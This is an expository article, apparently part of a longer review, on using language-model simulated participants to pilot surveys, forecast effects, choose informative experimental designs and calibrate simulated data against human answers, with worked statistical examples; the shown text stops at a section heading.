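The tool generates profiles that fit the survey's target population. It writes a life story for each without using the survey, so that the story does not hint at the answers. One profile describes a 63-year-old tatami maker in Kurashiki who left school at fifteen to become an apprentice. The survey's education question has no option for apprenticeships, and the tool includes a few such mismatches on purpose. GLM-5.2, an open model, then plays each participant and answers one question at a time. Hazra and colleagues chose it because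 users can see its *reasoning trace*, the text it produces before the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then critiques each question, using all its answers and traces and a list of known design errors. The researcher decides which critiques to act on, and the tool redrafts the questions they concern.

One survey asked how often in the past 30 days people had encountered online content created or substantially modified with AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "Not sure", because such a person could not tell. Another answered "Often", because someone familiar with AI would spot more of it. The question therefore mixes how much AI content people see with how well they recognise it. The tool suggested asking about content that people *believed* came from AI. This wording makes clearer what the question measures, but it still does not separate exposure from recognition.

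Hazra and colleagues compared the tool with two alternatives on this survey, which has 112 questions if each row of a grid counts separately. In the first, a human pilot, they paid six people $25 each to answer the survey and criticise every question, but only two offered any criticism. In the second, they had Claude Opus 4.6 criticise the survey without simulated participants. Four of the researchers then rated the critiques from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (serious).

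| Source of critiques | Critiques of existing questions | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with simulated participants | 82 | 2.44 |
| Claude without simulation | 34 | 2.31 |
| Human pilot | 103 | 1.53 |

Critiques made with simulation were, on average, about as good as those made without it. The tool's main advantage was that it found more problems. It found 49 problems rated 2 or 3 that Claude alone had missed, while Claude alone found 11 that the tool had missed. On the 14 questions that received critiques from all three sources, the tool's critiques were also rated higher than the others.

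Simulation may not explain all of this, because the tool used a newer version of Claude than the comparison did. A cleaner test would give the same model the same instructions with and without the traces. The raters were also judging their own system, and on only one survey. The human pilot was a weak baseline, since people who write little criticism may still reveal a misreading when an interviewer asks them to think aloud.

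Twelve researchers also tried the tool on their own studies. One of them surveys women in Ethiopia about access to digital finance. The tool flagged that her questions about whether "the wife" could use her husband's phone did not fit the many women in her target population who were widowed, unmarried or heads of household. It also flagged that the survey asked women without a phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. Her team had recently found and fixed similar problems during fieldwork without the tool, which makes this better evidence than the ratings. But a few such matches cannot show how many of the tool's other warnings were false alarms.

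The researchers lowered the tool's severity rating for 199 critiques and raised it for 51. Of the 11 who gave an overall assessment, seven said many or most of the critiques identified genuine problems. Five said using the tool took longer than reviewing the study alone, and four said it took less time. Researchers who worked in India and Ethiopia found some simulated participants unrealistic, and one complained of a "1980s archetype" of Indians, but still considered the critiques accurate.

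A more basic objection is that a reasoning trace may not show how the model arrived at its answer, and earlier research suggests that it often doesn't. Hazra and colleagues reply that a trace only needs to supply a possible reading of the question. This is a good reply if the researcher treats each trace as a suggestion, because she can reread the question and judge whether a person might understand it that way. However, it doesn't justify drawing conclusions from the number of traces. Fourteen traces supported the critique of the question about AI content, but we can't infer from this how many people would misread it. All the traces come from one model, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a question is clear.

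Hazra and colleagues did not test whether the redrafted questions produce better data. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to the old or the new wording and asking some in each group to explain their answers.

### The cost of an inflated effect

Predicting the size of an effect for a power calculation requires much more accuracy. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

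$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the standardised effect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.4 needs about 98 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 needs about 392.

Suppose the true effect is 0.2 but the simulation doubles it, as GPT-4 did on average in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive. The researcher recruits 98 people per group and has only a 29% chance of a significant result. If she gets one, her estimate will exaggerate the effect, because with so few people an estimate must be at least 0.28 to be significant.

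Smaller errors also matter. If the simulation predicts 0.25, she recruits 251 people per group and has 61% power. If it predicts 0.1, she recruits about 1,570 per group, which wastes money but gives her a sound experiment. She can also avoid relying on the prediction by planning for the smallest effect that would matter to her.

### Forecasting from the study plan

A researcher can also skip the simulated participants and ask a model to forecast the effect from the study plan. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested this on preregistered economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The studies' results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access.

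Two language models turned the plans into 14,103 questions, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. Most of these questions had no clear counterpart among the published results. The main analysis uses 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The table shows the mean squared error in standard deviation units, with each paper weighted equally. A dash means the model's training data might include some of the results.

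| Forecast | Results since January (1,459 questions, 36 papers) | Results since May (862 questions, 21 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0398 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0323 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0327 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.0213 |
| Always zero | 0.0856 | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0745 | 0.0348 |

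Every model did better than two simple rules, always predicting zero and predicting the average effect. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had 47% less error than the first rule and 39% less than the second. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect. Leaked results are unlikely to explain this, because the models still did better than the average effect after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

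Astra's mean absolute error was 0.098, nearly twice its median error, because some forecasts were far off. An error of that size can leave a study underpowered. If the true effect is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.3, a researcher who relies on the forecast recruits 174 people per group and has 46% power. The forecasts are somewhat more accurate than these errors indicate, because the published results contain sampling noise. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's mean squared error fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145.

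The models also gave a range that was meant to contain the published result 80% of the time. It did so 75% to 83% of the time for five of the models and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Errors were generally larger when the range was wider, so the width gives some indication of how hard an effect is to predict. A researcher could therefore plan for an effect near the lower end of the range instead of the middle. This is cautious, because the range also allows for sampling noise in the published result.

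Direct forecasts seem to exaggerate effects less than simulations do. Regressing the published results on Astra's forecasts gave a slope of 0.86, whereas forecasts that doubled every effect would have given a slope of at most about 0.5. But Vivalt did not include simulated participants among the benchmarks, so the improvement may come from the newer models or the different studies. GPT-4, which Ashokkumar and colleagues used mostly on survey experiments, is more than three years older than Astra. Gui and Toubia's grocery experiment allows a more direct comparison, and a forecast of the whole experiment did better than simulated shoppers.

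A researcher who is still choosing her sample size also has less information to give the model. Finished plans often state the sample size and the smallest effect the study could detect, which give clues to what the designers expect. Longer plans also tended to produce better forecasts, although those studies may have been easier to predict.

### Choosing among treatments

A researcher who only wants to decide which treatments to try needs a ranking, not the sizes of the effects. The ranking does not have to be very accurate if she uses it to drop weak candidates rather than to choose the best one.

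Suppose she has 20 messages whose true and simulated effects both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The message that ranks first in the simulation is truly the best only about 22% of the time, but the best message is in the simulated top half about 85% of the time. She can test only that half on people and run a fairly small risk of losing the best message. If she also tests two or three messages from the bottom half, she can check whether they are less effective on people too.

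A treatment with a modest average forecast may still be worth testing if its effect is uncertain, since the experiment will show whether it works unusually well. It can therefore make sense to rank treatments by something other than the average forecast. Vivalt compared a ranking by the average with a ranking by the 90th percentile, the value that the result has a 10% chance of exceeding, according to the model. Switching to the 90th percentile replaced between 21% and 40% of the effects in the top tenth.

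### How much one answer reveals

Researchers run some experiments to learn about the participants, for instance how risk averse they are. They want to ask the most informative questions. The *expected information gain* of a question is how much its answer will reduce, on average, the uncertainty about a parameter such as risk aversion.

Suppose half of the participants are bold and half are cautious, and each lottery question offers a safe and a risky option. The uncertainty about a two-way outcome with probability $p$, measured in bits, is

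$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If the bold type chooses the safe option with probability $p_1$ and the cautious type with probability $p_2$, the expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG} = h\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_1)+h(p_2)}{2}.$$

The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the answer when she does not know the participant's type. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if she knew it. The difference is how much she would learn about the answer from the type, which always equals how much she would learn about the type from the answer.

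| Question | Bold type chooses safe | Cautious type chooses safe | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits |
| B | 2% | 10% | 0.33 − 0.31 = 0.02 bits |

Question B usually reveals little about whether a participant is cautious or bold. 94% of participants choose the risky option, which lowers the probability that they are cautious only from 50% to 48%. A safe answer would raise it to 83%, because the cautious type chooses the safe option five times as often as the bold type, but only 6% of participants give that answer. With question A, either answer moves the probability by 30 percentage points.

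The best question also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, give the example of measuring political orientation. A moderate question is best for placing a typical person on a left–right scale, while an extreme one is better for identifying extremists.

The calculation relies on the assumed percentages, so its usefulness depends on whether real answers are as informative as it predicts. Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues (2016) checked this in *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, using a task in which people see four coin flips and predict the next one. They used *explicit behavioural models*, which are formulas for the probability of each answer. In one model, people believe the coin is fair, and in another, they learn from the flips whether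 it favours one side. After two heads followed by two tails, people are equally likely to predict heads or tails under both models, so their answer cannot distinguish the models. After four heads, the probability that they predict heads is still 1/2 under the fair-coin model but 5/6 under the learning model.

The researchers added a third model, in which people learn how often the coin switches sides, and randomly assigned 351 people to the 16 possible sequences. Across the sequences, the correlation between expected and actual information gain was at least 0.857 in every comparison of models.

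Ouyang and colleagues also re-examined a classic experiment on how people learn categories. The original experimenters' constraints allowed 933 designs, and the best of these had an expected information gain 2.5 times as high as that of the design they used. When Ouyang and colleagues tested both designs with 60 people each, about 10 participants in the best design provided as much information as about 30 in the original.

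"Actual information gain" in these tests means how far the answers shifted the probabilities of the models being compared. It can be high even if all the models are wrong, as long as the answers clearly favour one of them.

### Choosing the next question from the last answer

How much a question is expected to reveal about a participant depends on their previous answers. In an *adaptive experiment*, a program calculates the expected information gain of every available question, asks the one with the highest gain, updates its estimate of the participant, and repeats until no question is worth asking.

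Suppose the researcher has several lotteries for which each type's choice probabilities are the same as for question A, and she stops when the expected gain from another question falls below 0.1 bits. If a participant chooses the safe option, the probability that he is cautious rises to 80%, and the expected gain from a second question is 0.18 bits. If he chooses the safe option again, the probability rises to 94% and the expected gain from a third question is 0.07 bits, so she stops. If his second choice is risky, the probability returns to 50% and the expected gain from a third question is 0.28 bits, so she continues.

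Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, ran two adaptive experiments in real time with a total of 200 people. They used explicit response models, in which the chance of a correct answer can depend on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. One experiment used trivia questions to measure how much people knew about a subject, and needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed test. The other searched for the trivia question that best distinguishes people with a college education from those without one. The program favoured questions that seemed to work well but also tried ones whose value was still uncertain, and it identified the best question up to three times as accurately as a fixed design.

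A threshold like the 0.1 bits above can end an experiment too early, because several questions together may reveal a lot even if the next one alone reveals little. Gautheron and colleagues suggest continuing until the uncertainty about the participant is low enough. Their software can also run the whole experiment with artificial answers before any participants arrive, which helps to find programming errors.

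### When a better design changes the conclusion

Valentin and colleagues tested optimised designs on 326 people in a bandit task with three slot machines. They compared three explicit models of behaviour:

- people repeat a choice that has just paid, and otherwise favour the machines that seem most likely to be best
- people usually choose the machine with the best record, but tend to stick with their last choice or to avoid it
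- people switch between exploring the machines and exploiting the best one

Conventional bandit tasks use machines that pay out with moderate probabilities. The search for informative tasks led to more extreme probabilities, as in a task with two machines that always pay and one that never does. In that task, people lose nothing by switching between the two winning machines, so those who keep switching reveal a tendency to avoid their last choice. When payoffs are random, people also switch because a machine has just failed to pay, which makes the tendency to avoid the last choice harder to see.

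The optimised tasks left less uncertainty than the conventional ones about which model described each person and about that person's parameters. But they also changed which models fitted best. The model in which people stick with or avoid their last choice fitted 45% of participants best in the optimised tasks and 14% in the conventional ones, while the model in which people explore or exploit fitted 18% and 51% best. Because the researchers had assigned people at random, the two groups should have contained similar people. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may adapt their strategy to the task, which none of the three models allows.

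Even if the behavioural model is correct, the design with the highest expected information gain is not always the most practical. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a planner pays to click on parts of a branching tree and reveal their rewards, then picks a path. The planners were simulated using an explicit model, and there were no human participants. The hidden parameters were how many steps ahead a planner looks and how many rewards it remembers. Deeper trees generally gave more information about these parameters in total, but shallower ones usually gave more per click, which matters if participants have limited time.

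Dubey and colleagues also report that the tree with the highest expected information gain did not always identify the parameters most accurately, but their evidence for this is thin. In one test, a four-level tree identified 100% of the planners and the more informative five-level tree identified 83%. With only six types of planner, that may be a difference of one case. In the simulated data used to estimate information gain, the five-level tree was more accurate, at 88% against 80%. Dubey and colleagues also note that a two-level tree always identified one simple type of planner, but its accuracy across all six types was only 17%, which a program would also get by giving the same answer every time.

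### How a search can exploit a simulator's mistakes

Hazra et al. and Vivalt used language models. Ouyang et al., Gautheron et al., Valentin et al. and Dubey et al. used explicit behavioural models to choose informative designs, so their results do not show that language models can do so.

A researcher could estimate the expected information gain of a lottery question by giving a model a bold persona and a cautious one, asking each the question many times, and comparing their shares of safe answers. She could then compare thousands of questions, including variations in wording that no formula covers. But simulated participants with the same profile tend to answer too uniformly. Suppose the bold persona chooses the safe option 2% of the time and the cautious one 98%, while real people with the same profiles choose it 40% and 60% of the time. The expected information gain would be 0.86 bits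 in the simulation but only 0.03 bits with people.

Such errors do more harm when a researcher searches through many questions. Suppose the simulation is right about 990 of 1,000 questions, and the most informative of those 990 is worth 0.28 bits. For the other ten, it wrongly predicts a split of 2% and 98%. If the researcher asks for the ten most informative questions, she gets those ten. Checking 20 random questions before the search would probably not have revealed the errors, because there is an 82% chance that none of the ten would be among them.

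Anything that affects the model but not people can cause such an error. This is similar to overfitting persona prompts to one task, except that the search selects questions instead of prompts.

Explicit models carry a similar risk. Searching for tasks on which their predictions differ may turn up tasks where one of them predicts human behaviour very poorly. Valentin and colleagues warn that the consequences may be especially severe in adaptive experiments, where each question depends on what the program has inferred so far. They recommend limiting how extreme the designs can be and using several different high-scoring designs instead of only the best one.

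The researcher also needs to check the selected questions on people. In the example with the personas, asking each person two similar questions would reveal the mistake. If the two types choose the safe option 2% and 98% of the time, as in the simulation, 96% of people will choose the same kind of option both times. If the true figures are 40% and 60%, only 52% will. Thirty participants are enough to see a difference that large. The overall share of safe answers would not reveal the mistake, because it is 50% in both cases.

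She should include some questions that the simulation rated as average or poor, as Ouyang and colleagues did by testing all 16 coin sequences. If the top-rated questions don't separate people better than the others do, the search has failed.

She can test the measure by randomly assigning people to the optimised questions or to standard ones, and then giving everyone the same new set of choices. If the optimised questions measure risk aversion better, people's answers to them should predict the new choices better. She should also compare the two groups' estimates. Valentin and colleagues discovered the problem with the models through this comparison, and the lower uncertainty in the optimised group would otherwise have hidden it.

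## When simulated data can stand in for human data

After piloting a design on simulated participants, a researcher still has to pay for the human study, and some researchers propose skipping it. They reason that if a model's answers agreed with people's in past experiments, and the new experiment resembles those, the model's answers can replace human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach *validate-then-simulate*, a term from the sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans.

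Some researchers validate a model against human data on one version of a game and then change only the number of rounds, while others take a match in a few trust games as grounds for studying human trust in general. Few have tested whether a model that matches human data still does so on new material. Jacy Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that compared models with human participants. According to Hullman and colleagues, only one of these studies, an early version of the study of 70 survey experiments, compared a model's predictions with human forecasts on new scenarios.

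Hullman (2025) argues in a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, that a language model's success on some tasks is not sufficient evidence that it will succeed on related ones, though for a person it often would be. Someone who can work out (9/5)*x* + 32 can also work out (7/5)*x* + 31, but earlier research found a language model that could reliably do only the first, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, who invented silicon samples, now also ask for evidence task by task. Their paper *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025) proposes guidelines for establishing whether a model succeeds or fails at a particular task, and for what researchers may infer from the result.

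According to Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan's *Large Language Models* (2024), simulated data can validly replace human data only if there is no training leakage and the model's errors do not change the target estimate.

### When the model has seen the study

If a study's results have leaked into a model's training data, the model may reproduce them perfectly from memory. Its accuracy on that study is then little evidence of how accurately it would predict the results of studies it has not seen.

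Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage in descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. From the description alone, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time and the Senate 92.5% of the time. Predicting failure every time would have been more accurate, at 92.6% for the House and 94.0% for the Senate, because so few bills pass. The researchers found better evidence of leakage when they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word.

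Telling the model to ignore everything after the bill's date barely helped, since it still completed 330. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

Researchers can avoid leakage by using a model whose developer released its weights before the study existed, or by using unpublished materials. They can also allow for it by testing a random sample from a defined set of scenarios, as Manning and Horton did with their family of games. However, most of the strongest models are closed, and their developers disclose at most a training cut-off date. Ludwig and colleagues also warn that companies may keep training these models, possibly on the materials that researchers submit.

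### Small errors that change an estimate

The errors that researchers can tolerate in simulated data depend on what they want to estimate. If they want an average, the errors have to cancel out. If they want a difference between two groups or a treatment effect, the average error has to be the same in both groups or conditions.

Hullman and colleagues use the example of a regression of donations on political affiliation. If $Y$ is a person's donation and $Z$ is 0 for supporters of one party and 1 for supporters of the other, then

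$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Z + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the variation within each party and $\beta_1$ is the gap between the parties' average donations. Suppose (all figures invented) that the averages are 20 and 24 dollars, so the gap is 4 dollars. A simulation errs downwards for the first party and upwards for the second, and gives 18 and 26. Each average is off by only 2 dollars, and if the parties are equally large, the overall average of 22 is exactly right. But the gap is now 8 dollars, twice the true one.

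In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the simulated answer minus the human one, the simulated gap is

$$\tilde\beta_1 = \beta_1 + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

Here the covariance is 1 and the variance of $Z$ is 1/4, so dividing the first by the second adds 4 dollars to the gap. If the simulation had overstated both averages by 10 dollars, the covariance would be zero and the gap would be correct, even though the errors would be much larger.

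Adding simulated participants makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. If donations have a standard deviation of 10 dollars within each party, 200 simulated participants give a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 to 10.8 dollars for the gap. With 20,000, the interval narrows to 7.7 to 8.3 dollars, which is far from 4. *Using LLMs as a Source of Behavioral Data* (Van Loon, 2026) lists false precision among the faults of silicon samples, along with biased treatment effects and misrepresented subgroups.

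Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every estimate and every population only if it reproduces the human answer everywhere. This standard is strict because it covers any question a researcher might ask. Limiting the size of every error limits the bias but does not remove it, because the errors may still vary with the explanatory variable. A single estimate can be unbiased despite large errors if they do not vary in this way, but checking this requires human answers from the study the researcher wants to skip.

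Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) considers online experiments that randomly show users one of two versions. It argues that the assumptions that justify replacing users with a language model become less plausible the more a new treatment differs from past ones, and that simulation would be most useful for the treatments that differ most.

Yang (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* that pretrained models yield estimators whose squared prediction error matches the lowest achievable. If the match were exact for the people and conditions of an experiment, the predictions would equal the average human answer in each condition, so the treatment effects would be right.

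A near match is a much weaker guarantee, because a small increase in prediction error can come with a large error in the treatment effect. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 among people with the same profile in the same condition. The best possible predictor then has a mean squared error of 625. A model that is 2 points too high in the treatment condition and 2 points too low in the control condition has an error of 629, only 0.6% more, yet it overstates the treatment effect by 4 points, which is at least as large as many real effects. The same problem occurred in Li and Ji's climate experiments.

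### Ninety per cent accuracy

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for a related task, in which researchers analyse labels that a model has assigned to documents. In their simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias at roughly 30%.

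Labels that are mostly accurate can still distort a comparison. Suppose 30% of one newspaper's articles and 50% of another's criticise the government, and the model mislabels one article in ten from each. If it labels uncritical articles as critical in the first newspaper and does the reverse in the second, both appear to be at 40% and the gap of 20 percentage points disappears. If it errs the other way, the gap doubles. Even random mistakes shrink the gap to 16 points. They raise the first newspaper's figure to 34%, because it has more uncritical articles to mislabel than critical ones, and leave the second's at 50%.

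A 95% confidence interval will contain the true value only 40% of the time if the estimate is biased by about 2.2 standard errors. Labelling four times as many documents with the same model would halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged, so the interval would then contain the true value less than 1% of the time.

### Correcting the simulation with human answers

Instead of assuming that the errors are harmless, a researcher can measure them. In *statistical calibration*, she gathers human answers from a random subset of cases and simulates those same cases. Let $f(X)$ be the simulated answer for profile $X$, with $N$ simulated profiles in the large sample and $n$ people in the shared one. The corrected average is

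$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average simulated answer. The second is the average of the human answer minus the simulated answer, among people for whom the researcher has both.

In the donation example, she recruits 100 supporters of each party. Supporters of the first party give 19.60 dollars on average, and their simulated counterparts give 17.80. She therefore adds 1.80 to the large simulation's average of 18, which makes 19.80. Supporters of the second party give 24.30 and their counterparts 26.10, so she subtracts 1.80 from the large simulation's average of 26, which makes 24.20. The corrected gap between the parties is 4.40 dollars instead of 8.

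She has to correct the quantity she wants to estimate, which here is the gap between the parties. The errors for the two parties nearly cancel, so a single correction for the whole sample would have been about zero and left the gap at 8. In a regression, she would regress the simulated-minus-human errors on the explanatory variable and subtract the resulting coefficient from the one estimated on the simulated data.

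Ludwig and colleagues tested this on congressional bills whose topics trained people had already labelled. They drew samples of 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for only 250. Uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and, on average, more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

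The correction also makes the choice of prompt less risky. Because every corrected estimate is of the same human quantity, a poor configuration widens the confidence interval but does not bias the result. The corrected estimates still differ by chance, so a researcher who tries 252 configurations and reports the most striking result will still mislead readers.

### How many people a simulation is worth

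If the simulated answers are poor, the correction adds noise. Researchers therefore give the simulation a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\right).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human answer, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average simulated answers in the large sample and the shared sample, respectively. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 gives $\bar Y$ alone. This is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine trusted measurements with a model's predictions.

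With unlimited simulated answers, $\bar f_N$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and the simulated answer for the same person. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. It is then $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, as if the researcher had recruited $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people. The table shows what this means for 200 people. The last column assumes that human and simulated answers are equally spread out.

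| Individual-level correlation | Worth with the best weight | Worth with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 people | 143 people |
| 0.5 | 267 people | 200 people |
| 0.7 | 392 people | 333 people |
| 0.9 | 1,053 people | 1,000 people |

When simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of free simulated answers replaces 67 human participants. Giving the simulated answers full weight is worse than leaving them out if the correlation is 0.3.

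The correlation in this table is different from the correlation between simulated and human treatment effects, which Ashokkumar and colleagues found to be high. Suppose every simulated participant in a condition gives the same answer, equal to the human average for that condition. The simulated effects then match the human ones perfectly, but $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are identical and cancel, so the 200 people are still worth 200. A researcher who mistakenly entered a correlation of 0.99 between effects into the formula would conclude that they were worth about 10,000.

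People's inconsistency also limits the gains. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.6, even a model that predicted each person's typical answer exactly could reach an individual-level correlation of only about 0.77. With that model, the 200 people would give as precise an estimate as 500 people would without it.

### Gains in real experiments

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses prediction-powered inference to plan studies that combine human and simulated participants. It treats human responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. Researchers who know the cost of each can calculate the cheapest mix that gives the precision they need.

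According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined estimate was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of 13%. If the formula for an average roughly applies here, this gain implies an individual-level correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions, and unlimited predictions would have been equivalent to only about 11,400 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14% in two large social surveys, using 100 human answers for the correction.

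These gains may still justify the cost, because predictions are cheap. But a researcher who has the profiles can also use them in an ordinary regression to reduce the noise in her estimate. Li and Ji's regressions predicted individual answers slightly better than their language models did, so a fair test would compare a mixed design with a regression on the same profiles, and not only with a raw comparison of averages. A language model is more likely to improve on a regression when the profiles contain text, such as interviews, or when the human sample is too small to fit a good regression.

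Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, adapt the approach to randomised experiments. One of their estimators simulates each profile in both conditions. If $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(0)}$ are the simulated answers with and without the treatment, the estimated effect is

$$\overline{S^{(1)} - S^{(0)}} + \left(\bar Y_1 - \bar S^{(1)}_{1}\right) - \left(\bar Y_0 - \bar S^{(0)}_{0}\right).$$

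The first term is the average simulated effect in the large sample. The brackets contain the human-minus-simulated differences for the people in the treatment and control groups. Simulating each profile in both conditions helps because a profile that scores high in one usually scores high in the other, so much of the variation between profiles cancels. Other versions weight each condition separately, for cases where the model predicts one better than the other.

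Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), includes an example with a budget of 5,000 dollars, where each person costs 5 dollars and each prediction costs 1 cent. The recommended design has 970 people and 7,500 additional simulated profiles, and is as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 people. However, the data are artificial, and the guide generates the predictions from the outcomes. The correlations between the two, 0.64 and 0.77, are far above the 0.35 implied by the moral dilemmas.

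The guide's first example also shows that a more precise estimate may not be statistically significant. The true effect is 0.3. The estimate from the 200 people alone is 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.76. Adding the predictions narrows the interval to between −0.01 and 0.37 and lowers the estimate to about 0.18, which is closer to the truth but no longer significant.

All these methods need the shared cases to represent the population that the researcher simulates. If she uses students' answers to correct a simulation of the whole country, she learns only how the model errs about students. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension for such samples that remains valid if she correctly models either who takes part or how people answer. The model must also not have trained on the human answers used for the correction, and she must use the same model and prompt to simulate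 the human participants and the additional profiles.

Van Loon and Kanopka's estimators also require random assignment to conditions, but they are unbiased even in small samples, whereas the usual confidence intervals for prediction-powered inference rely on large samples. The software uses half of the human participants to choose the weight $\lambda$ for the other half, then swaps the halves, so that the same answers are not used both to choose a weight and to estimate the effect with it. It accepts one set of predictions at a time, but *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) combines an experiment with predictions from several models and also preserves valid inference.

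Researchers need human data to estimate the correction, and once they have enough of it, they may be able to answer their question without the simulation. Hullman and colleagues think mixed designs will appeal most where extra precision is valuable and participants are expensive to recruit, as in trials of health interventions.

### The six fallacies

Some critics object to substitution for reasons that go beyond the size of the errors. Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, lists these mistakes:

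- equating the prediction of tokens with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking agreement with human answers for an explanation of them
- attributing human qualities to AI systems
- treating social identities as if each had a fixed essence
- using model data as a substitute for human evidence

A researcher who only wants to know the average donation can accept the points about intelligence and human qualities without changing her method, because a calibrated estimate doesn't depend on whether the model thinks. The point about explanation is more serious for anyone testing a theory, because calibration can establish the size of an effect without showing why people respond as they do.

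Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which models given a social identity tended to answer more as outsiders expected of that group than as its members did. A model that simulated party supporters as their opponents see them would exaggerate the gap between the parties, as in the donation example. Calibration can remove that error if the human sample includes enough supporters of each party, but it may include only a handful of people from a small minority.

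Dillion and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might replace participants in some research on moral judgement, partly because simulated respondents don't tire of long questionnaires. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, reply that human subjects are indispensable in such research in several ways. The two positions may be partly compatible, since a model may be useful for predicting moral judgements even though a claim that people hold a certain view has to rest on evidence from people at some point.

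Hullman and colleagues worry that cheap simulation may shift research as a whole towards questions that models handle well, such as how people react to short written messages, and away from those that depend on tone of voice or gesture. Calibration cannot prevent this, because it only corrects the answers to questions that researchers have already chosen.

### Simulating first and testing later

Defenders of simulation often stop short of claiming that it can fully replace human participants. The uses in Stanford University's summary include testing assumptions, running pilots and estimating sample sizes. Kozlowski and Evans use the term *simulate-then-validate* for exploratory work in which researchers simulate many studies and then run the promising ones on people. The magazine Nautilus mentions exploratory research that cost 2,125 dollars with AI surrogates and would have cost an estimated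 375,000 dollars with human participants.

This use is safer because a human study follows, but it saves money only if the simulation picks out promising hypotheses. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and the simulation produces a significant effect for 80% of the true ones. In Cui and colleagues' replications, the worst model produced significant effects in 83% of the cases where people had shown none. At that rate, the simulation would select 8 true hypotheses and about 75 false ones. About 10% of the selected hypotheses would be true, the same as before selection.

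A small human pilot with 20% power would select 2 of the 10 true hypotheses and, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, between 4 and 5 false ones, so about 31% of its selections would be true. A researcher who simulates first should therefore select by rank instead of significance, and record how the rejected ideas compared. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories should routinely publish both the simulated rankings and the later human results, so that others can learn how far to trust a ranking in their field.

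### People whom nobody can ask

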